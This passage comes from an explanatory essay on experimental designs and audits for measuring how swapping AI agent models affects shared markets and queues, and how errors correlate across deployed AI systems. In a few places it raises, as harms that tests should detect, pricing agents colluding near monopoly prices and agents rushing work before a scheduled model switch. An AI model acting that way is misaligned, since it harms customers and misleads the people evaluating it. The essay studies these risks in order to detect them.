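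With 100 old agents, the queue receives 100 requests and completes 95 jobs, or 0.95 per agent. With 100 new agents, it receives 1,000 requests and completes 50 jobs, or 0.50 per agent. The global effect of the switch is therefore −0.45 jobs per agent. In an A/B test with 50 agents of each kind, the queue receives 550 requests and completes 72.5 jobs, an average of 1.32 for each new agent and 0.13 for each old agent. The estimated gain from the test is 1.19 jobs per agent, even though switching all the agents would nearly halve output.

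The difference in means would be a good estimate of the global effect if each agent's outcome depended only on its own model. This condition is the main part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). It is violated when one unit's outcome depends on which treatment other units received, which is called interference. In the queue, an old agent gets 0.95 jobs when the other agents are old and 0.13 when half of them are new, even though its own model is the same in both cases.

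Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, describe interference with a simple equation:

outcome of agent i = α_i + β·Z_i + γ·ρ_i

Here α_i is the agent's outcome when nobody has the new model, Z_i is 1 if the agent itself has it and 0 otherwise, and ρ_i is the share of its competitors that have it. The direct effect is β and the indirect effect is γ. In a shared queue, both groups face nearly the same ρ, so γ drops out of the comparison and the A/B test estimates β alone. The global effect is β + γ. (The queue doesn't follow this equation exactly, because the advantage of a new agent shrinks as more agents switch.)

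Interference can also hide a harm completely. Suppose the queue gave every agent an equal share of the completed jobs. With half the agents on each model, every agent would get 0.725, and the A/B test would find no difference between the models. Many collective harms are probably hidden this way, since everyone who uses a polluted codebase or an overpriced market suffers about equally, whichever model caused the problem.

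SUTVA also requires the treatment to be the same for everyone who receives it. An AI provider that quietly updates a model during a test, without changing its name, violates this requirement too.

### Swapping whole clusters

If agents interfere only with their neighbours, the tester can divide them into clusters and give each cluster a single model. Suppose the company has 20 separate queues of 100 agents each, and tosses a coin for each queue to decide which model all its agents will run. The estimator is the average output per agent in the new-model queues minus the average in the old-model queues. This gives 0.50 − 0.95 = −0.45, which is the correct answer.

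This works only if nothing important crosses the boundaries between clusters, and even small leaks can distort the result. Suppose an all-new queue is next to an all-old one, and every agent sends 3% of its requests to the neighbouring queue. New agents now average 0.73 jobs and old agents 0.72, because even a few requests to the uncrowded queue raise an agent's average considerably. With a 10% leak, the figures are 1.02 and 0.43, so the test once again favours the harmful model.

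The tester can correct much of this by measuring the queues instead of the agents. With the 10% leak, the new agents' home queue completes 54.5 jobs a minute and the other completes 90.5, a difference of −0.36 per agent. That understates the harm but has the right sign. An aggregate outcome is less misleading here because it counts the jobs that new agents take from old ones as well as the jobs they gain.

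The best-known measurement of this kind of bias comes from the accommodation site Airbnb. In March 2019, Holtz and colleagues ran a pricing test of about six days on 2.6 million listings, giving some higher guest fees and others lower ones. They first grouped the listings into clusters of up to 1,000 that people tended to view in the same search. The test was a meta-experiment, meaning that it compared two experimental designs. In a random quarter of the clusters, they randomly assigned a fee level to each listing separately, while in the rest they randomly assigned one fee level to the whole cluster.

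When each listing's fee was set by a separate coin toss, higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing. When fees were assigned by cluster, the estimated reduction was 0.277. The estimates probably differ because a guest who sees both kinds of listing side by side chooses the cheaper one, and the test counts that booking as lost although Airbnb still receives it. The gap is 19.76% of the first estimate, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 29%. An earlier version of the paper, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), put the share at 32.60%, which some people may still quote. The published estimate is a lower bound on the bias, since guests can also compare listings from different clusters.

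The bias didn't change the direction of the result in this case, since higher fees reduced bookings under both designs, but the queue shows that this isn't guaranteed. Airbnb's hosts also paid little attention to one another. Only 21.3% had looked at a competitor's page in their area during the previous month. Pricing agents may check their rivals every few minutes, so they could interfere with one another by reacting to each other as well as through customers' choices.

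Randomizing by cluster makes an experiment less precise. The clustered part grouped nearly two million listings into 5,960 clusters, each randomly assigned as a unit, and each listing's data contributed roughly 2.5 times as much variance as in the other part. A company with only four queues as its clusters would have four random assignments, however many agents it runs.

Choosing good clusters therefore matters. Holtz and colleagues score a set of clusters by adding up the strength of interference between every pair of units in different clusters, so a lower total is better. They couldn't observe this strength directly, so they estimated it from how often people viewed two listings together. An operator of AI agents could estimate it from message logs, shared files and common customers. On Airbnb, clustering removed 26% of the estimated effect in areas with good clusters and 15% in areas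 with poor ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Agents may also keep changing whom they deal with, so that last week's clusters no longer fit. *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (Jia, Frazier and colleagues, 2025) studies designs that redraw the clusters at the start of each block of time. Its estimator uses an agent's outcome only if the agent and everyone it recently dealt with had the same model, and it gives more weight to outcomes that were less likely to meet this condition. For example, if an agent's contacts lie in three clusters, all three get the new model in only one of eight assignments, so each such outcome counts eight times. The estimator reduces the bias from leaks but uses fewer observations.

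### Switching the entire system back and forth

A company with a single queue can't compare clusters, but it can run a switchback experiment. It divides time into blocks and tosses a coin for each block to decide which model all hundred agents use. Because the agents never run on different models at the same time, they can't bias the comparison by taking jobs from one another. The averages should be 0.50 in new-model blocks and 0.95 in old-model blocks.

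Switchbacks assume that carry-over, the effect of earlier blocks on later ones, is absent or lasts only for a known time. Suppose old requests linger in the queue, so output stays at its previous level for 20 minutes after each switch. If the company alternates the models every hour, new-model hours average 0.65 and old-model hours average 0.80, so the measured effect is −0.15 instead of the true −0.45. If it switches every 20 minutes, each block shows the output of the block before it, and the new model appears to raise output by 0.45.

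The standard remedy is to discard periods that might still reflect an earlier model. Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, give an estimator that does this. For a single system it is:

effect = average over periods of Y_t × [N_t / P(N_t = 1) − O_t / P(O_t = 1)]

Y_t is the output in period t. N_t is 1 if the system ran the new model in that period and throughout the ℓ periods before it, and 0 otherwise. O_t is the same for the old model. P is the probability, under the coin tosses, that each of these indicators equals 1. If carry-over lasts at most one period (ℓ = 1) and the company tosses a fair coin for every period, each probability is 1/4. On average, half the periods then drop out of the estimate, and each of the others has a weight of four.

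Missault and colleagues also switch many items at different times, which makes the estimate more precise. At each moment a fixed share of the items gets the new treatment, and every item gets it equally often. Their results hold only if items don't affect one another, so in the example an "item" must be a whole queue. Switching the hundred agents at different times would bring back the original bias.

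Even a system that handles a lot of traffic gives few independent units. In Liu and Zhong (2026), *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, a ride-hailing company tests a higher fare on 20,000 requests in blocks of 1,000, which gives only 20 independent assignments. Their test can join neighbouring blocks into longer sections, keep the sections that had one treatment throughout, and calculate how often randomly reassigning those sections would give an equally large effect. Twenty blocks make ten sections of two, and about five of these will have a single treatment. There are 32 ways to reassign five sections, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03.

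Liu and Zhong also test how long carry-over lasts. They start with a short period and check whether assignments further back still affect the outcome, then lengthen the period until they no longer detect an effect. The result is a minimum duration, because a small experiment can miss a weak effect. Another of their tests checks for anticipation, where a future switch affects current behaviour. For example, agents that can read the deployment schedule might rush jobs through before the model changes.

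Carry-over is probably worse with AI agents than with fares, because the new model's notes, agreements and code stay in place when the old model returns. In the opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, some groups never went back to their earlier state after an outside push ended. Discarding data, however many hours of it, would not fix a switchback in such a population, because the old model's later blocks would still reflect a state the new model created. A tester can check for this by ending the experiment with a long spell on the old model and seeing whether the aggregate outcome returns to its starting level.

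### Randomising both sides of a market

A queue has roughly two sides, the agents that want jobs done and the machines that do them. Suppose the queue runs on 20 identical machines, which the tester splits into two sets of 10. Each set can complete 50 jobs a minute, minus 0.05 per request.

One option is to split the market into two isolated halves, so that 50 new agents use only set A and 50 old agents use only set B. Set A receives 500 requests and completes 25 jobs, while set B receives 50 and completes 47.5. Output per agent is 0.50 for the new agents and 0.95 for the old, so the difference in means gives the correct −0.45. This works if half the market behaves like the whole.

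A small, isolated part of a real market often behaves differently from the whole. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of isolation alone on a short-video platform run by Snap. They gave every group the same recommendation policy, so no group received a treatment. When they kept viewer traffic at 10% and cut the share of creators visible to those viewers from 70% to 10%, the time people spent viewing new, unfamiliar content fell by 12.3%. In a smaller market with 2% of viewer traffic and 2% of creators, it fell by 29.8%. The effect on time spent viewing all content was about a tenth as large.

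The explanation is that a smaller catalogue contains fewer excellent matches for each viewer. A larger platform doesn't always solve this. If exceptional matches are common enough (a "heavy tail"), the loss in a market containing a fraction p of the creators is approximately:

loss = 1 − p^(1/a)

The number a is lower when exceptional matches are more common. With a = 10, isolating a tenth of the creators lowers performance by about 21% on any large platform. This loss affects both arms, so the comparison may still favour the right model, but the tester can't tell how well either model would perform in the full market. A collective failure that needs many participants might not appear in either arm.

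Another option is to keep the market whole and use the new model only for certain agent-machine pairs. Say every agent splits its requests equally between two sets of machines, A and B. Half the agents use the new model for requests to set A, and all other requests use the old model. The agents that use only the old model then each get 0.07 jobs a minute from set A and 0.475 from set B. This difference shows the harm to agents that didn't switch, which would look like poor performance by the old model in an ordinary A/B test. In total, the sets differ by 11.25 jobs a minute, half of what the difference would be if every agent used the new model on set A.

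The tester can also randomise only the machines. All hundred agents use the new model with set A and the old model with set B. Set A completes 25 jobs and set B completes 47.5. Doubling the gap to cover both sets and dividing by 100 agents gives −0.45 again. Johari and Murthy (2026), in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments*, argue more generally for randomising whichever side is scarcer. They prove that this removes the main part of the bias, under fairly mild conditions, when one side of a market greatly outnumbers the other. It also need not reduce precision much, because the scarce side limits the number of matches. However, their model describes customers booking listings and doesn't cover a queue that slows down under load.

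The earlier paper *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) also found, using a market model, that the better side to randomise depends on the balance of supply and demand.

These designs must deliver the new model to only some interactions. That is easy for an agent that holds separate conversations, since software can choose which model handles each one. This approach fails if the agent's memory carries lessons from one conversation to another, or if agents can choose where to send their requests. In the queue, a request to set B succeeds 95% of the time and one to set A only 5%, so any agent that notices will move to set B and crowd it.

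### Changing the share of agents swapped

Companies normally introduce a new version gradually, and testers can use this rollout as an experiment. They give the new model to different shares of the agents and record the average output of all agents at each share.

| Share of new agents | Jobs per new agent | Jobs per old agent | A/B difference | Average of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.95 | – | 0.95 |
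| 10% | 4.76 | 0.48 | +4.29 | 0.905 |
| 50% | 1.32 | 0.13 | +1.19 | 0.725 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.06 | +0.54 | 0.545 |
| 100% | 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 |

The A/B difference favours the new model at every stage, and by the widest margin when the test is smallest. But the average of all agents falls steadily from the start. The tester estimates the global effect by fitting a curve to that average and comparing its values at 0% and 100%. A straight line through the averages at 10% and 50% correctly predicts 0.50 at full deployment.

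The method assumes that the outcome depends on how many agents have switched, not which ones, and that the outcome changes smoothly between the shares tested. Suppose the queue's software crashes when it receives more than 800 requests a minute, which happens once 78 agents have switched. A tester who stopped the ramp-up at 50% would still predict an output of 0.50, when the true figure is zero. The populations that De Marzo and colleagues studied have such thresholds, so a tester who extrapolates from a low share should first check for them in a sandbox.

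A gradual ramp-up also makes it hard to separate the effect of the new model's share from the effect of time. If demand falls every August, a company that expands the new model over the summer could mistake the seasonal drop for an effect of the model. To separate the two, the company can set the shares in random order or use different shares in different queues. Each queue or block of time still counts as only one observation.

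Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, use the pattern in the table as a warning sign. If overall performance gets worse as the apparent winner receives more traffic, the A/B test has probably picked the wrong winner. A company can check for this with data it already collects during a launch.

### When both models learn from the same data

Li and colleagues developed the check for a different problem, called symbiosis bias, in which the models affect each other through shared training data rather than through competition. Online services often train their recommendation algorithms on users' reactions, and during a test of two algorithms, both may learn from the same pool. Each algorithm's performance then depends partly on data that the other produced.

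Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two couriers. Courier X delivers on time 90% of the time and courier Y 80%. A "greedy" agent tries each once and then always picks the one with the better record. There is an 8% chance that X's first delivery is late and Y's is on time. The greedy agent then uses Y forever, because X's on-time rate stays at zero and Y's always remains above zero.

If the greedy agent shares records with a second agent that occasionally tries both couriers, it soon learns that X is better and switches to X. The second agent still pays for occasional deliveries with Y, while the greedy agent benefits from the results, so the greedy agent looks better in the test. But if the company gives every agent the greedy program, no agent keeps trying both couriers, and some groups get stuck with the worse one.

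Li and colleagues prove this for bandit problems, where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. They measure regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. When the greedy algorithm runs alone, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When it shares data with any of a broad class of exploring algorithms, its expected regret stays below a constant, and the A/B test picks the wrong algorithm. But if an algorithm is worse because it explores too much, sharing data doesn't change which algorithm wins the test.

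The mixed population hides the greedy program's fault but doesn't cause it. Testing the program by itself would reveal the fault, so this isn't an interaction-only failure. Similarly, if AI agents share notes about which suppliers are honest, a model that never checks suppliers could look efficient as long as the other agents do the checking.

Cong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, also found the bias in practice, in a large test on a global recommendation system. According to Li and colleagues, the new algorithm recommended more recent content, and users of the unchanged algorithm began to consume more recent content too. The test assigned whole countries to one algorithm or the other, so contact between users was an unlikely explanation. Even when clusters keep users apart, one algorithm can still affect the other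 through shared training data.

Cong and colleagues simulated three remedies: assigning whole clusters, training each algorithm only on data from its own users, and dividing both the users and the content. Each reduced the bias somewhat, but separating the data gives each algorithm less to learn from, which may make a small test group's algorithm look worse than it would be at full scale.

### Swaps among AI agents so far

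The closest published experiment is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person beforehand, and the agents then negotiated on Slack without further human input. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, two in which every agent used Opus 4.5 and two in which each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants didn't know which model represented them.

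In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

The global effect is hard to infer from these figures. A seller's extra $2.68 comes from the buyer. If the two price effects add up, moving everyone from Haiku to Opus would raise the average price by only 23 cents, and the gains from better prices would cancel out. The extra deals might be a real benefit, or Opus agents might have taken them from Haiku agents, just as the new agents took jobs in the queue. A market with only Haiku agents would help distinguish these possibilities, but Anthropic didn't run one.

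Comparing whole markets would also give only four data points, two all-Opus markets and two mixed ones, and chance alone would rank both all-Opus markets above both mixed ones one time in six. The design is also partly a sandbox. Employees exchanged goods based only on the results of one all-Opus market, so the random assignment of models never cost anyone money.

The participants hardly noticed the disadvantage. On a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anyone who swaps models should therefore measure outcomes directly rather than wait for complaints.

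Its sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had agents trade books for employees in six offices. Anthropic then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. Reruns solve the problem of having too few markets, but they can't show how people would change their behaviour after a bad trade.

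*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) offers a method for choosing which agents to swap. "Guardrail" here means a limit on losses to a protected group, not a safety filter on an AI model. In the paper's ride-hailing example, a company pays drivers extra to work in certain zones, which can draw them away from neighbouring zones that already have poor service. The method estimates how each plan would affect those neighbouring zones, then subtracts allowances for random error and for bias. It accepts a plan only if the result is within the limit, and otherwise changes nothing.

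In a simulator based on 3.1 million New York trips, 0.06% of the plans chosen this way broke the limit in the main scenario. Plans picked by their estimated effect, without the allowances, broke it 16% of the time. The safer method chose no plan in about a quarter of the runs. Kim and colleagues warn that the protection can fail if the method leaves out some of the ways zones affect one another. That would be a serious problem with AI agents, because the ways they influence one another may be unknown.

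A similar limit in the queue might be that agents left on the old model must not lose more than 0.1 jobs a minute. Swapping one agent reduces the others' output from 0.95 to 0.87, which is within the limit, but swapping two reduces it to 0.80, so the company would have to stop at one.

When a provider retires a model, its users must switch to another by a set date, which gives analysts another opportunity to measure the effect of a swap. If everyone switches on the same day, an analyst can only compare before with after, and anything else that changed that week could explain the result. If users choose their own dates, careful operators may switch later than careless ones, which would bias a comparison between early and late switchers. An operator with several queues could avoid both problems by assigning each queue's date at random within the notice period. The swap would happen anyway,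 so the experiment adds almost no work. The operator should also record whether it rewrote the agents' prompts for the new model, because the measured effect includes any such changes.

These studies measure bookings, viewing time, regret, prices and trips, and none was designed to detect collective misalignment. To detect it with a swap, the tester would have to define a harmful aggregate outcome in advance, such as the margin above competitive prices, and run several independent populations entirely on each model. Even then, the swap would reveal only differences between the two models, so it would show no effect if pricing agents on both settled near the monopoly price. A third group of markets, with prices set by a simple program or by human managers, would expose the harm the two models share.

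### Exposing a market to a suspected failure

Deploying a model in a live market to test a suspicion that it will do damage there risks harming people who never agreed to take part. In the half-and-half test of the queue, agents on the old model lose 86% of their output. Their users may belong to another company and not know that a test is running. If the suspected failure is price-fixing, customers overpay until the experiment ends, and the tester may be breaking competition law. Missault and colleagues note that even in an ordinary price test, showing different users different prices could amount to price discrimination.

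The best argument for testing is that companies will replace their models anyway. Each queue moved to the new model loses 2,700 jobs an hour, or 45 a minute. A company that tests the model on four of its 20 queues for an hour loses 10,800 jobs, and it will easily see the drop if queues normally differ by only a few jobs a minute. If it switches all 20 without a test, it loses 54,000 jobs every hour until somebody works out the cause. This argument applies only to a model that the company would otherwise deploy, so it doesn't justify releasing one that has already failed in a sandbox just to confirm the result.

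A live swap assumes that the tester can undo the damage. Bringing back the old model restores a queue within minutes, but it may not restore a market in which agents have reached agreements, spread false information or driven a competitor out of business. The tester should therefore first check in a sandbox whether the population of agents recovers after the old model returns. If recovery is doubtful, the first live test should involve a small population that has little contact with others, even if the result is less precise.

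Consent is hard to obtain from a whole market, and telling people about the test may change how they behave. Project Deal was a reasonable compromise for a small group. Everyone had volunteered, Anthropic revealed the models afterwards, and nobody had to honour a deal from a mixed market. A tester can't provide all of these protections in an open market, but can set a level of harm at which the test stops automatically, give someone outside the project the authority to stop it earlier, and set aside money to compensate people who lose. Existing ethics reviews may not require any of these measures. A committee at MIT classified the Airbnb experiment as exempt, although the experiment changed the fees on more than two million listings.

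A tester can sometimes avoid the dilemma by running the swap in the opposite direction. If a deployed system may already have a failure, the tester can replace the suspected model in some clusters and leave the others as they are. This exposes nobody to new harm from the suspected model, and a fall in prices or a rise in completed jobs after the swap is as informative as the reverse. The tester still needs good reason to consider the replacement safe. Once the results are clear, leaving the remaining clusters on the old model also becomes hard to justify.

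## Auditing a whole ecosystem of AI systems

A company can swap models only in the agents it controls. Agents from twelve employers may screen the same job applicant, but no employer can see whether the other eleven rejected that person. An ecosystem audit examines all twelve employers' decisions together.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that consider the same ten strong candidates and each wrongly reject two. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers. If each rejects a different pair, everyone gets at least two offers. Auditing the companies one at a time gives an error rate of 20% for each company in both cases.

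### From a list of systems to a failure matrix

1. List the deployed systems that the affected people encounter, and how much each is used. One system that handles 90% of applications matters more than ten that handle 1% each.
2. Map what the systems share, such as models, vendors, training data, prompts, tools and sources of information. Agents that run on different models may still read the same news feed.
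3. Give every system the same cases, with the instructions and tools it has in deployment.
4. Record the results in a table with a row for each case and a column for each system, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Toups and colleagues call this the failure matrix. A row of 1s is a systemic failure, meaning that every system failed that person.
5. Compare the number of such rows with the number that independent systems would produce.

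The auditor has to define failure before the third step. For a medical test, failure can mean a wrong diagnosis. Hiring often has no agreed right answer, so the auditor may have to count all rejections, including rejections of people no employer should hire.

### Who can get access

| Access | Who has it | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Anyone | Draw up a partial list of systems and components |
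| Paid queries to a model or service | Anyone, within the provider's terms | Test for joint failure, but without employers' private prompts and data |
| The complete deployed agent | The organisation that runs it | Test the system that people actually face |
| Decisions across many employers | A vendor that serves them, or a regulator that can demand records | Count real people whom all of them rejected |
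| Training data and component lists | The developer | Find dependencies that outsiders can't see |

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, sorts deployments by who governs them. When one organisation governs every agent, it can order the whole audit. When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, no single one can order the whole audit, but the rules could require each member to run the same test cases and hand over the results. In open environments, such as the public internet, no central authority exists, so an auditor depends on public documents, paid queries and volunteers. The framework identifies who can act on each risk but makes no policy recommendations.

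Registries help with the first two steps. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first public database of deployed agents, and it records each agent's base model, tools, uses and risk-management practices. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. It lists no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields, and only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Most of the agents don't disclose by default that they are AI, so an outside auditor may struggle even to complete the list.

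Experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 included multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They also called for research on monitoring groups of deployed agents and on identifying agents so that people can trace each agent's actions. They acknowledged that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than those for single agents.

### Measuring joint failure

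Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. They measure it with a ratio:

H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k)

Here f₁ is the failure rate of the first system, f₂ that of the second, and so on. H is 1 if joint failures are as common as they would be if the systems failed independently. Suppose three systems each wrongly reject 20% of applicants. If their errors were independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of applicants would be wrongly rejected by all three. If the actual share is 8%, H is 10.

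H is hard to compare between ecosystems because its maximum depends on the systems' failure rates. Three systems that each fail 20% of people can't jointly fail more than 20%, so H can't exceed 25. If each fails 2%, H can reach 2,500. The auditor should therefore also report the percentage of the most accurate system's failures that all the other systems share, which in this example is 8/20, or 40%.

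Toups and colleagues used data from 2020 to 2022 to compare three commercial services on each of eleven datasets. The services recognised spoken commands, facial expressions or the sentiment of a text. On all eleven datasets, joint failures were more common than they would be if the services failed independently. The table shows four of the datasets. Its third column and last two columns are calculated from the published failure rates.

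| Dataset | Failure rates | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed | H | Share of the best service's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 4.9 | 59% |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 | 53% |
| RAFDB (faces) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4.0 | 54% |
| IMDB (text) | 14%, 22%, 48% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3.0 | 32% |

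On FLUENT, the other two services shared a slightly smaller part of the best service's failures than on DIGIT, and all three services failed together on far fewer cases, even though H makes FLUENT look far worse.

A high H doesn't show why the systems fail the same people. Suppose a tenth of applicants have unusual CVs. Three systems with no component in common each reject 92% of these applicants and 12% of the rest, and their decisions are independent within each group. Each system rejects 20% of applicants overall, and all three reject the same 7.9%, so H is about 10.

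Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for difficulty, because what is hard for one observer may be easy for another. They had no trouble labelling the faces that all three services had misread. This is a good reason not to excuse the failures, since the people affected have no other service to turn to, however hard their cases are. But it isn't enough to conclude that a shared component caused the failures. To look for one, the auditor can calculate H separately for groups of similar cases. In the example, H drops to 1 within each group.

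Comparing AI systems with people also helps. Toups and colleagues compared models that diagnose skin conditions with dermatologists and found that the dermatologists' outcomes were more homogeneous. However, the models agreed with each other more often, whether right or wrong, on images of darker skin than on images of lighter skin, and the dermatologists showed no such difference.

### Why a list of shared parts isn't enough

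Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components makes outcomes more homogeneous. In one set of experiments, they trained several models either on the same examples or on separate samples from the same source. Sharing examples generally raised H but hardly changed error rates, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference.

Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. The researchers built some image classifiers by adapting one such model and trained others from scratch. They expected the adapted classifiers to have the most homogeneous outcomes, but the classifiers trained from scratch were more homogeneous. They suspect that those classifiers had all learned the quirks of one small dataset, and that broader training would have reduced this effect. A map of shared components can therefore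 help auditors decide where to look for joint failures, but it can't replace testing for them.

Improving each system separately may not do much either to reduce joint failures, the cases that every system gets wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment service corrected 303 of its errors on one dataset, but none were on cases that both other services had also gotten wrong. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues examined, cases that both other services had gotten wrong made up 27% of the errors a service could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct.

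### Different companies, same mistakes

Buying language models from several companies may not prevent joint failure, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of over 400 entries on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with the 33% and 13% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

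More accurate models had more similar errors. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points on that leaderboard, but nearly seven on the other. Some of this similarity may come from the questions, because very accurate models get mostly hard questions wrong, and these may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for this.

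Testing can also reveal connections that no registry lists. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An auditor who finds such a pair has good reason to ask both companies about a possible connection.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that the number of providers or model families may overstate how diverse a system is. It argues that auditors should measure how the models' behaviour is related, then check that measurement against actual failures.

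*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who gave a 50% chance of heads for every toss of a fair coin would therefore have perfectly correlated errors. An auditor who uses this measure needs a comparison group, such as people forecasting the same events.

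Using a language model to decide which answers are correct would also distort an audit. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself.

### Rejected by every employer

Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rank real CVs for the same job, each for a different employer that would interview its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview. That share would have been 75% if every employer had used the same model, the same as with a single employer, and about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the employers had ranked applicants independently at random. Using different models therefore helps a great deal, but much less than independent rankings would.

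*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examines real hiring decisions by employers that used one vendor's screening algorithm. More applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if the employers had decided independently. In an earlier study of 108 US employers, which didn't all use one screening procedure, the rate was close to that expected from independent decisions. This comparison supports the idea that sharing a vendor causes more applicants to be rejected everywhere, but it doesn't isolate the vendor's effect. The earlier study used invented applications, and real applicants probably differ more in their qualifications, which would also lead more employers to reject the same people.

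An overall rate of joint rejection can also hide differences between groups. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion in hiring, so an audit should report the joint rejection rate separately for each group.

Whether joint rejection is harmful depends partly on how many jobs there are. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, so half would go without a job whichever models the firms used. When all the firms used one model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because the same people received many offers and could choose. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. The smaller benefit from extra applications favours people who have time for only a few.

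The firms did worse with one shared model than with a mixture of models, because they were less likely to hire the applicants whom people had rated highest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) had already shown that sharing an algorithm carries risks for decision-makers even when nothing unexpected happens.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines the extreme case in which algorithms do all the hiring and firms' decisions are as correlated as possible. It argues that if this case is fairly benign, milder ones probably are too. The argument works best for jobs and other things in fixed supply. Correct diagnoses aren't in fixed supply, so nobody gains when every diagnostic system fails the same patient.

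### When a thousand agents share a model

An operator with many agents on one model needs to know how many could fail at once. Suppose each of N agents fails with probability p, and the correlation between any two agents' failures is ρ. The variance of the fraction that fails is:

variance = p(1 − p)[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

The first term in the brackets comes from each agent's own variation and shrinks as N grows. The second comes from pairs of agents and approaches ρ. With p = 5%, ρ = 0.2 and 1,000 agents, the standard deviation is about 9.8 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if the agents were independent. Increasing the fleet to a million agents reduces it only to 9.7. The standard deviation for the 1,000 agents is about the same as it would be for five independent ones.

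The auditor can estimate ρ from the failure matrix. For two agents with the same failure rate p:

ρ = (share of cases both fail − p²) / [p(1 − p)]

If two agents each fail 5% of cases and both fail the same 1.2%, the correlation between their failures (ρ) is 0.2. This estimate suits agents that receive the same input at the same time, such as a news report or a software update. Failures will usually be less correlated when agents handle unrelated cases.

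Using several models reduces the risk only as far as their failures differ. If the operator splits the 1,000 agents equally among five models that fail independently, the standard deviation falls to 4.4 points. If failures of different models have a correlation of 0.1, it falls only to 7.6 points.

The standard deviation also doesn't show how bad the worst outcome could be. In one fleet, all the agents might fail together on about 1% of occasions, and 4% of them on the rest. In another fleet with the same p and ρ, about a quarter of the agents might fail on one occasion in five, and hardly any on the rest. The first fleet is much more dangerous if people rely on at least some agents working.

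In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) examine the worst outcomes. They claim a shared model creates a risk that adding agents doesn't reduce. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but their monograph, dated 22 August 2026, is preliminary and gives only their own views.

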